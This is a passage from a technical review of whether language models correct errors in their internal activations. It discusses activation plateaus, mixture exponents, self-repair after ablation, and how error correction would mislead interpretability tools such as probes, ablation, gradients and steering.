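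Plateaus also depend on how features combine. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by replacing each active SAE direction in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. A more careful version also preserved the angles between the strongest direction and the others. Real activations had flatter plateaus than either version. If every sparse combination of SAE directions were a valid codeword for the model, the plateaus should have been equally flat. Either the SAE's directions are not the model's features, or the model protects only some of their combinations.

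### Rotating towards two directions at once

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a test that compares candidate features with their own mixtures. It takes a real activation a and a unit vector d perpendicular to it, and rotates a towards d by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α × a + sin α × |a| × d,

where |a| is the length of a. A rotation by 20° leaves 94% of the original activation in place whatever the direction, so the flaw in the 2024 comparison does not recur.

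They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They did this for 30 anchor prompts, each five tokens of ordinary web text, and took the median response at each angle. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the weaker of the two could produce. A single threshold for all directions had failed because the sizes of their effects differed too much, by a factor of up to 70 on one measure.

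For a pair of directions d₁ and d₂, made perpendicular to each other, they then rotated towards mixtures

d = cos φ × d₁ + sin φ × d₂.

At φ = 0° the mixture is purely d₁, at 90° it is purely d₂, and at 45° it is even. Each φ has its own plateau-breaking angle α. If α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two pure directions, the results fit the curve

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

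The curve's only free parameter is the exponent p. At p = 2 the curve is a quarter of a circle, and as p grows it bulges outwards towards the corner of a square. For a direction contrasting wealth with poverty and another contrasting the genders, the best-fitting exponent in Gemma-2-9B was p = 2.40, and the measured points were within 1.2% of the curve on average.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also checked that such mixtures have a meaningful effect on the model's output. They gave the model the opening "The other day I met someone who" and rotated its activations by 30° towards a mixture of the poverty and feminine directions. The model's continuation was about a homeless woman. This suggests that the mixture combines the two concepts, although effective steering does not establish that a direction is a feature.

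### What the exponent means

Suppose both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle. Substituting φ = 45° into the curve gives

2 × (sin α / (√2 sin α₁))ᵖ = 1,

so the even mixture has to be pushed

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as far as a pure direction, as measured by sin α. At p = 2 this factor is 1, and the network responds only to the overall size of the disturbance. At p = 2.4 it is 1.06. If p is infinite, each direction has a fully independent threshold. Because an even mixture of length 1 has only 0.71 along each direction, it must be 41% longer to reach either threshold. If the pure directions broke the plateau at 20°, the mixture would break it at 21.2° for p = 2.4 and at 28.9° for independent thresholds. The measured effect is therefore a small departure from p = 2.

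The effect is larger for mixtures of many directions. An even mixture of k perpendicular directions has to be pushed k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, or 1.56 times as far for k = 200 and p = 2.4. This may explain why Lee and Heimersheim found so little difference between real and artificial directions. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that the difference between two real activations is a mixture of a few hundred features. Such a mixture would have much less of an advantage than a pure direction.

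### Candidate features and controls

The main candidates were 33 contrastive directions. Each is the difference between the average activations on two matched sets of at least 30 prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They cover 14 concepts with two poles, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 of 528 possible pairs with a cosine below 0.1 in magnitude, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them.

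They tested two other kinds of candidate: the 33 SAE directions most active on a sample of short texts, and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with the largest possible effect on later layers.

The three controls were random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere; PCA directions, along which real activations vary most; and random-difference directions. Like the contrastive directions, random-difference directions are averages of 30 differences between texts, but the texts are paired at random and share no concept. They are the strictest control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in lacking a common concept.

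| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture at the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The intervals come from resampling directions rather than pairs, because each direction occurs in many pairs. The contrastive directions are clearly separate from every control. The SAE directions are only just separate, and the interval for MELBO overlaps those of all three controls.

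The SAE result is also hard to reconcile with preliminary experiments from March 2026 on three models, including Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions, but most SAE directions behaved like random ones. Both findings can be true, since p compares pure directions with their mixtures after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, and the experiments used SAE directions selected in a different way. But a correcting network should respond to its features at smaller angles than to random directions, so the SAE directions have at most one of the two expected properties.

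### Rotation, variations and a toy network

If p reflects how well the directions match something in the network, it should fall when the match gets worse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned both directions in each of 40 contrastive pairs towards random ones, and the median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

They also varied the procedure for contrastive directions. They disturbed layers 5, 10 and 20, measured the response at earlier layers, halved and doubled the threshold, and added the disturbance instead of rotating. They measured the response by angle and by change in predictions. They took the anchor prompts from English and Chinese Wikipedia and from program code, and tested five more models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Mean exponents ranged from 2.24 to 2.63 and medians from 2.11 to 2.50, so the effect does not depend on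 one model or one way of measuring.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a network with known features. It had the same design as the trained denoising network, but with random connections and only two adjustable numbers, the input gain and the output scale. It had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. For true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one example, the plateau ended at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3 for two features, 4.70 for their even mixture, and 5.93 for random directions.

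In this network, too, p fell towards 2 as the directions turned away from the features. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, it had already fallen to 2.3–2.6. Candidate directions in a language model probably match the true features imperfectly, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard the measured 2.3 or 2.4 as a likely lower bound for the true features. The toy network is evidence that imperfect matches lower the exponent, but we can't use it to estimate how much they lower it in a language model. The toy network has on-off features and an activation function shaped like a restoring step, so a language model's exponent could fall off quite differently.

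### Why p = 2 cannot privilege enough features

The exponent bears on superposition through a counting argument. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response to a disturbance v rises with the sum

w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + w₃|f₃·v|ᵖ + …,

where the f's are feature directions and each w is the network's sensitivity to one of them. When p = 2, a single symmetric matrix with one row per dimension determines the whole sum, however many features contribute to it. Such a matrix has at most as many separate sensitive directions as the space has dimensions, so it cannot single out more features than that.

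For example, three equally important features might lie in a plane at 120° to one another. A disturbance of length 1 along one of them has projections of 1, −½ and −½ onto the three features, and the squares of these add to 1.5. A disturbance at right angles to that feature has projections of 0 and ±0.87, whose squares also add to 1.5. The sum is the same in every direction, so the response does not reveal which directions are features. If the sensitivities are unequal, the response does vary with direction, but mixtures of the most sensitive features produce a larger response than the least sensitive feature does.

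An exponent above 2 removes this limit, although not in every arrangement. At p = 3, the same three features give 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 at right angles to it, so the features are slightly less sensitive than what lies between them. In many dimensions, the overlaps are smaller and the result is better. Suppose there are n features in random directions in d dimensions, all with the same sensitivity. A random disturbance of length 1 has a projection of about 1/√d on each, so the sum is roughly n/d^(p/2). A disturbance along a feature has the same background plus 1 for the feature itself. Features therefore stand out clearly as long as n is well below d^(p/2). With the constants included, the background equals the feature's own contribution at the following numbers of features in 4,096 dimensions:

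| p | Number of features |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 |
| 2.4 | about 18,000 |
| 3 | about 164,000 |

An exponent of 2.4 would thus allow several times as many privileged features as dimensions, but not the hundreds of thousands that some researchers imagine. The fitted exponent may be too low, though, because the fit assumes that only the two chosen directions contribute to the response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim justify this assumption by noting that features overlap little and the curves fit well. But many small overlaps can add up to a large background. If the true exponent were 3 and the background were as large as a feature's own contribution, the fitted exponent would be about 2.36 and the curve would still match the data to within about a quarter of a percent, so a good fit cannot rule out a large background.

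### Robustness without superposition

In 2024, a commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that plateaus can occur without superposition, an objection that still applies to much of this evidence. A good model must give nearly the same answer to nearly identical inputs. For example, changing the worked examples before an exam question slightly changes the activations, but it should not change the answer. Training therefore favors flat output around real activations, but not around artificial ones. If the model also reads information along particular directions, disturbances along those directions will have the largest effects.

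Heimersheim agreed that the results do not show whether the model uses superposition, but replied that the objection explains why a model should be robust, not how. The difference between kinds of disturbance disappeared when he disturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. The robustness therefore seems to come from the layers in between and not from the final conversion of activations into predictions. Something in those layers suppresses the disturbance, whether or not its purpose is to remove interference.

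Learned robustness of this sort explains plateaus well, but it is less clear that it explains the exponents. General insensitivity to small changes would not make a mixture of two concepts harder to detect than either concept alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make the same point, writing that their main result does not depend on what causes plateaus. But then the result shows only that the network responds differently to certain directions than to others.

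### A return to familiar activations

Real activations may occupy a small, curved part of activation space, often called the data manifold, and later layers may move a perturbed activation back towards it. Such a network would correct errors without treating any fixed set of directions as features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that this explanation is broadly consistent with their observations.

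The best evidence for it comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They worked with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They passed circles of constant-length activations through blocks of layers and measured how much each activation grew in length and how far neighbouring activations moved apart. In some experiments they removed the preceding text to isolate the feedforward layers.

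Real activations grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while artificial activations with the same mean and covariance tended to shrink at many layers. At the best layer, a cut-off on growth separated the two with a score of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The layers also stretched the space between two real activations along a circle through both, which created a barrier, whereas two artificial activations usually shared one region. Finlayson and colleagues describe the real activations as lying in separate attracting basins, packed close together.

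Artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through more layers. Their growth approached the normal rate, and some moved into a basin. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. Part of the drift could also occur simply because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the artificial activation gradually becomes a smaller share of a sum that the model itself has mostly produced. The shrinkage is harder to explain this way, because a layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in many dimensions.

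Some basins correspond to recognisable distinctions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins along the direction that controls refusal. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

A network could have both basins and feature directions. If it stores on-off features, its codewords would be separate attracting points, and a feature direction would lead from one to another. Any sparse combination of features should have a plateau if the network corrects each feature separately, but only the usual combinations should if it returns activations to familiar regions. Giglemiani and colleagues found weaker plateaus around artificial combinations, which favours the return to familiar regions, provided that SAE directions are good approximations of the features. The exponents favour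 separate correction, because returning activations to a smooth surface gives no particular reason for p to exceed 2 along contrastive directions but not along random differences.

### Separate thresholds and cancellation

A network without superposition can also produce p above 2. Suppose wealth and gender have perpendicular directions, and each has its own neuron with a negative bias. A disturbance has no effect until it pushes one of the neurons past its threshold. An even mixture of the two directions has to be 41% longer than a disturbance along just one of them to do that, so p is infinite.

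The counting argument doesn't rule out this case. It shows that p = 2 is not enough if a network privileges more directions than it has dimensions, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only 33 contrastive directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Even perpendicular features would give p above 2 if they had separate thresholds. To connect the exponent to superposition, researchers would have to find more privileged directions than dimensions in the same layer.

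Thresholds of this kind may also leave errors in active features uncorrected. In both the language models and the toy network, the disturbances mostly switch on features that were absent, and a negative bias would be enough to keep these off, as in the idle circuits of Linsefors and Bushnaq. Testing for full restoration would require changing the strength of a feature that is already active and checking whether later layers return it to its original strength.

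Partial cancellation could also explain the extra 6%, without thresholds. If the effects of the two directions on the later layers are partly opposed, they partly cancel in a mixture, which then has to be larger to have the same effect. In a purely linear network, a cosine of −0.11 between the two effects would be enough. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added the two directions only with positive weights, so their curves cannot distinguish cancellation from thresholds. Reversing one direction, for instance from feminine to masculine, could do so. If cancellation is the cause, the effects would then reinforce each other and p would fall below 2, whereas separate thresholds for both poles would keep it above 2. The exponents of the controls make a general bias towards cancellation unlikely, but contrastive directions, unlike random ones, have meaningful signs, so they could still tend to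 cancel.

### Searching for features with the exponent

If p reliably marked features, researchers could search for directions that maximise it. The search would need only ordinary text, not labelled examples or an SAE. It would also avoid a weakness of SAEs, which may find a concept because it is common in the training texts rather than because the model uses it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to recover features this way in preliminary experiments, but the search instead found directions with a high exponent p that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

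Thresholds on neurons may be part of the reason. In the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, neurons do the rounding, and each neuron serves hundreds of features. A direction that strongly drives one neuron could therefore have a threshold and a high exponent without representing any single feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest running the search in the toy network, where one could compare the directions it finds with the true features.

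## Observations of layers and components that compensate for one another

In the perturbation experiments, later layers suppressed disturbances that researchers added. Language models also contain parts that offset one another in normal operation, or that change their output when researchers remove another part. Such compensation is error correction only if something has damaged a signal and the compensating part brings it back towards its correct value.

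### Opposition between adjacent layers

Each transformer layer adds a vector to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the vectors added by different layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the cosine between adjacent layers was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, so their contributions partly opposed each other. This opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. The contributions of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other.

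If two successive contributions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. This uses only 4% of the second contribution's squared length, so the layer mostly writes something else. Still, −0.2 is far from what chance would produce between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, where cosines are typically about ±0.016. Real layers favour certain directions, which makes larger cosines more likely. Patrawala and colleagues allowed for this by drawing independently from each layer's actual outputs, and a typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from the mean.

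The opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. It is missing from GPT-2 and Phi, perhaps because of dropout. GPT-2 still has activation plateaus, so plateaus don't depend on adjacent layers opposing each other.

Opposition is more frequent at some tokens than at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers had a cosine below −0.1 at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had higher counts than ordinary English words. The count also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

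Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the tokens with high counts are those whose meaning depends most on context. Under their "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, one layer writes several candidate features, and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this hypothesis directly.

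They did test whether a layer responds to the one before it: they rescaled the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input. Doubling that contribution strengthened the later layer's opposition to it. Removing it could turn opposition into reinforcement, especially in early layers.

They also calculated how a layer responds to small disturbances in its input. Along certain directions, the layer adds λ times the disturbance to the stream, so the stream then carries 1 + λ times the disturbance. For the directions most prominent in the previous layer's contribution, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer cancels disturbances along some of these directions and enlarges them by half along others.

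### Why cancellation need not be repair

A restoring step would produce a λ near −1 on its flat parts, but a layer that deletes everything along a direction has the same λ. If the permitted values are 0 and 1, a restoring step moves 0.1 to 0 and 0.9 to 1, whereas deletion moves both to 0. The calculation covers only small changes around each activation, so it cannot distinguish the two.

Deletion can be useful even when there is no error. A layer may write an intermediate result that only the next layer needs, and the next layer may then delete it to make room. Patrawala and colleagues are puzzled that the deletion comes so soon, because waiting would let several layers use the result. Under propose-and-reject, the deleted features are wrong for the context rather than damaged versions of the right ones.

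Partial cancellation is not necessarily repair either, because shrinking everything the previous layer wrote reduces signal and error alike.

### Self-repair after a component is removed

To find out what a component does, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average or its output on another text. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom gave a book to" using attention heads that copy the name "Anna". When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads in 2022, other heads, now called backup heads, did more of the copying.

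In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts and measured the score of the model's leading answer. A later attention layer often contributed more to that score, and late feedforward blocks, which normally lower it, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together recovered about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, although Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout teaches a network to cope with missing parts.

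Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

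Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of the correct token's score of 15, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by only 0.21, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head matters most, but they treat this figure as a rough guide. Normalisation enlarges interference as much as signal, so it does not correct errors.

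Another part comes from neurons that counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The network appears to have recovered 0.7 of the head's contribution, but the neuron was already cancelling that 0.7 before the head was removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, midway between "true" and "false", to −1, its value for the opposite answer. They then measured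 how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for each direction. The slope γ was negative for 52 of these directions, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights.

A counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −1 contributes −1 in normal operation and 0 when λ = 0. In an ablation, this would appear as a gain of 1, even though the counterweight followed the same rule throughout. A backup that switches on only when a signal disappears would instead have a response that stays flat and then rises after some point. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the test could be applied to followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

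In the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This is consistent with the earlier 30%, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shorten the residual stream as removing a head does. Their evidence is limited to one main task, and they chose the 81 directions for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. If the law holds more widely, much of self-repair is a linear response. A counterweight makes the answer less sensitive to one component, but it weakens that component's correct signals as much as its errors.

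A general repair mechanism should also respond to disturbances unrelated to the removed component's function. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks from a vision model with unrelated disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. This suggests that the compensating parts have related functions, and provides little evidence for a general repair mechanism.

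Some heads may still be real backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that the output of the first to do so signals to the others that the task is done. When they gave the backup heads the input that the original heads normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. This kind of redundancy can replace a missing result, but it does not remove small errors from an existing one.

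### Late layers that reverse an answer

Deng reported in *Wrong Before Right* (July 2026) that the middle layers of many models favour a wrong answer, which late layers then reverse. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail that reversed the answer, such as a negation. Deng decoded the residual stream at each layer as if that layer were the last and compared the scores of the two possible answers. The wrong answer often scored higher somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through the network.

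Decoding middle layers in this way can be misleading, so Deng also moved middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and measured which answer they made more likely. The test confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5 models, but in Llama-3 the lean fell from 0.72 to 0.023. Models therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on late reversal.

To test whether the late layers were responsible, Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, but the answer changed for 11% of the third of items with the strongest lean toward the wrong answer, and for none of the third with the weakest. In a second task, which tested who did what to whom, these figures were 29% and 3%.

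The late layers change wrong answers into right ones, but the middle layers may just not have finished the computation. In a sentence with "not", for example, a model might process the statement first and apply the negation later. The middle layers' lean toward the wrong answer would then be an intermediate result, and the late layers would not be repairing a damaged signal. Late reversal also isn't necessary for these tasks. Fine-tuning that penalized this lean reduced it by about two thirds in the Qwen models, with almost the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning.

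Late layers can also make an answer worse. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes models that process both images and text. When the two conflict, the middle layers often favour the correct answer from the image, and later layers replace it with the wrong one from the text.

### Damaged inputs and false starts

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then deleted or replaced some of the numbers in test sequences. The models often still predicted the next number correctly, although they had been trained only on undamaged sequences. When they succeeded, their activations at the final position tended to be closer to those for the undamaged sequence than when they failed.

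This looks more like error correction, because there is a known correct state to return to. But the redundancy is in the input. Two intact numbers can be enough to determine the rule, so a model can succeed without reconstructing the damaged ones. The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were damaged. After fine-tuning on damaged sequences, its accuracy fell to 50% only when 90% were damaged. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce some tolerance of damaged inputs, but it does not test whether layers remove interference that they create themselves.

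Models can also correct themselves over the course of a text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while they pushed its activations towards the topic of body positions. The model began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted successfully in 3.8% of responses. An unaltered model given the same off-topic openings to continue restarted more often, so the text already written is enough to trigger a restart. This kind of correction happens across tokens and does not require any layer to repair the activations of a single token.

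### Single points of failure

No single gate is essential in von Neumann's multiplexed circuits, but some language models do have essential weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few weights in OLMo-7B to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, which is as bad as guessing among 42,000 equally likely tokens. Four other models also collapsed when they removed weights that earlier work had identified as critical. In five further models, removing weights chosen only for their large size had no measurable effect, so size alone does not make a weight critical.

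Other work has found similar weak points. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting one normalisation parameter in LLaMA2-13B raised its perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000, while disturbing the corresponding parameter in another layer had no effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three neurons made Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produce garbled text. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) attributes sudden collapses in vision-language models to errors that exceed the network's ability to correct itself. But a network with no error correction would also collapse if it lost an essential part.

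These failures show that redundancy does not protect every component, but they provide little evidence about interference. The critical weights in OLMo produce unusually large activations, so removing them disturbs the network much more than interference does, and a restoring step can correct only errors below a certain size.

### Bit flips and low precision

Hardware faults also range from negligible to enormous. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768 and 1 into infinity. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) warns that such values can spread through a model's layers and make its output incoherent.

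In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected bit flips into three models on 13 tasks. The harm depended on which bit flipped, where and when, and flips in certain exponent bits did the most damage. Faults while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token were more harmful than later ones. They also report "self-correction" in early layers and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. In early layers, part of this may happen because later layers add to the residual stream and dilute the error.

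Low-precision arithmetic is a closer comparison with interference because it introduces many small, fixed errors. In Deng's tests, storing weights with four bits each and a separate scale for each small group changed one to four of about 270 answers. With three bits, accuracy was still 87–89%, but it fell to 45–59% when larger groups of weights shared a scale.

A network can tolerate low precision without any component correcting the errors, because independent rounding errors mostly cancel when a neuron sums thousands of inputs. Deng's results also suggest that late reversal does not provide this tolerance. Items on which the middle layers leaned strongly toward the wrong answer were more likely to fail when Deng damaged the late layers, but not when Deng reduced the precision of the weights.

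### Why the correct values matter

A feature can take any strength, so a layer that changes a reading from 1.14 to 1 may be repairing an error or destroying information. A vector that a layer subtracts from the residual stream could be interference, an intermediate result that has already been used, or a rejected candidate, and we can't tell which from its size and direction alone. Output scores aren't enough to tell either, because a score can recover without the original signal being restored.

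Even a direct test for restoration is hard to interpret in a language model, because researchers can add an error only along a direction they think represents a feature. If later layers do not remove the error, the model may not correct its features, or the direction may not represent one.

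## How error correction would mislead interpretability tools, and how they could detect it

Error correction would distort the measurements of many interpretability tools that researchers use to find features and circuits. Researchers often infer what a part of a network does from the effect of changing it, but a network that corrects errors in its signals hardly responds to small or isolated changes. Most of the distortions below are inferences from the constructed networks, because few experiments have applied these tools to a network with known error correction.

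### Probes and unused features

A linear probe is a readout that researchers fit to labelled examples, for instance to predict from a layer's activations whether a text is in French. If the probe works on new texts, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the model may never use it.

A network can have a very large number of unused features. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 on-off inputs, that is 499,500 readable ANDs before any training, and no later layer uses them. When only one input is active, the readout from their proof gives its AND with any other input as 0, give or take about 0.03. If both inputs were active, the AND would read 1.

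Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) found that probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. "A XOR B" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. It equals A + B − 2(A and B), so probes can read it wherever they can read A, B and "A and B". Hänni and colleagues therefore doubt that finding a direction that explains even 80% of a concept's variance is strong evidence that the model uses the concept, and they have the same doubt about SAE features.

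After a probe finds a feature, researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the activation along the probe's direction and seeing whether the output changes. In a network that corrects errors, this test can miss a feature that the model uses. If a layer rounds readings to 0 or 1, raising an absent feature to 0.2 has no effect because the layer rounds it back to 0. A null result is therefore evidence against the model using the feature only if the change was large enough to cross the rounding threshold.

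### Ablation of redundant copies

Suppose three neurons store the same on-off feature, and a later layer takes the majority by computing

ReLU(c − 1) − ReLU(c − 2),

where c is the sum of the three neurons. On an input where the feature is present, ablating neurons by setting them to zero has these effects:

| Copies ablated | Sum c | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Any one | 2 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 0 |
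| All three | 0 | 0 |

Ablating any one copy doesn't change the output, so a ranking by the effect of single ablations would put all three copies at the bottom, although the output depends entirely on them. Switching on one copy for an input without the feature doesn't change the output either, because the sum is only 1 and the output stays at 0. Researchers can see what the copies do only by changing more than one at once. If they remove the copies in every possible order and average the drop in output that each removal causes, each copy gets a third of the credit.

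Testing all combinations is rarely feasible, since 10,000 parts have about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) searches for harmful combinations instead. Its method, VPD, is a form of parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple parts. In a four-layer language model, VPD found about 10,000 parts in use, each of which reads one direction and writes one. For each token, VPD marks some parts as important. The output must then stay nearly the same when any combination of the other parts is removed, fully or partly.

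Under this criterion, VPD would have to mark two of the three copies as important, because removing any two would change the output. It would mark the third as unimportant, but the criterion doesn't determine which copy that is, so the choice would be arbitrary.

A real pair of parts in their model shows no such redundancy. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one part lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The single removals divide the odds of ">" by 6.4 and 3.8. If the two parts contributed independently, removing both would divide the odds by 24 and leave a probability of 0.048, close to the measured 0.046. If they were redundant, removing either one alone would have had little effect, and removing both would have had a much larger effect.

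Removing many parts at once can also mislead. A common way to find a circuit is to look for the smallest set of parts that preserves a prediction when everything else is off. Bushnaq and colleagues found that six parts were enough to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown", and that using only those six raised its probability from 0.586 to 0.895. But when the most harmful combination of the other parts was left on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six parts could produce "her" but not suppress competing answers. Searching for a set that preserved the prediction despite such combinations gave 150 parts.

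A circuit found by switching off the rest of the network would probably omit error correction too. With nearly all other parts off, little interference remains, so a correcting layer has little to correct and seems unnecessary.

The adversarial criterion can also fail in the opposite direction. In the rounding-layer example, each neuron adds up 750 readings with errors of about 0.003, which mostly cancel. An adversary that removes only the readings with negative errors leaves about 375 with positive errors. Those errors add up to about 1.1, far above the 1/3 that the layer tolerates, so idle connections would seem important. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar theoretical case, in which an adversary exploits interference in unused circuitry. They have not settled how robust a decomposition should be.

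### Gradients on a plateau

Gradients are a substitute for ablation that takes less compute. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly, and multiplying it by the activation estimates that activation's contribution. In the majority example with all three copies on, both ReLUs have a slope of 1 and the slopes cancel, so every copy has a gradient of zero.

The step function in the rounding layer has a slope of 0 below 1/3 and above 2/3, and a slope of 3 in between. A feature would therefore get no credit from its gradient when it is securely present, and a lot when it is nearly lost. Averaging the gradient along a path from 0 to 1 avoids this problem, because the slope is 3 for a third of the way and the average is 1, which is the full effect. In the majority example, raising all three copies together along the path gives each a third of the credit.

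However, a vanishing gradient isn't evidence of error correction, because the gradient of any function vanishes where the function levels off. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients underestimate the effect of removing an input to an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

### Steering and thresholds

To steer a model, researchers push its activations along a direction to strengthen a concept. If the model rounds its features, raising an absent feature to 0.3 does nothing, raising it to 0.6 produces 0.8, and raising it above 2/3 produces exactly 1. Researchers who tested only 0.3 might therefore conclude that the direction has no effect, or, if they tested only 1 and 2, that strength doesn't matter.

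Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B with large rotations of 20° and 30°. Sensitivity varies so much between directions that a single strength can be too weak for one and too strong for another. Researchers should therefore vary the strength and include random vectors of the same length.

### SAE reconstruction errors

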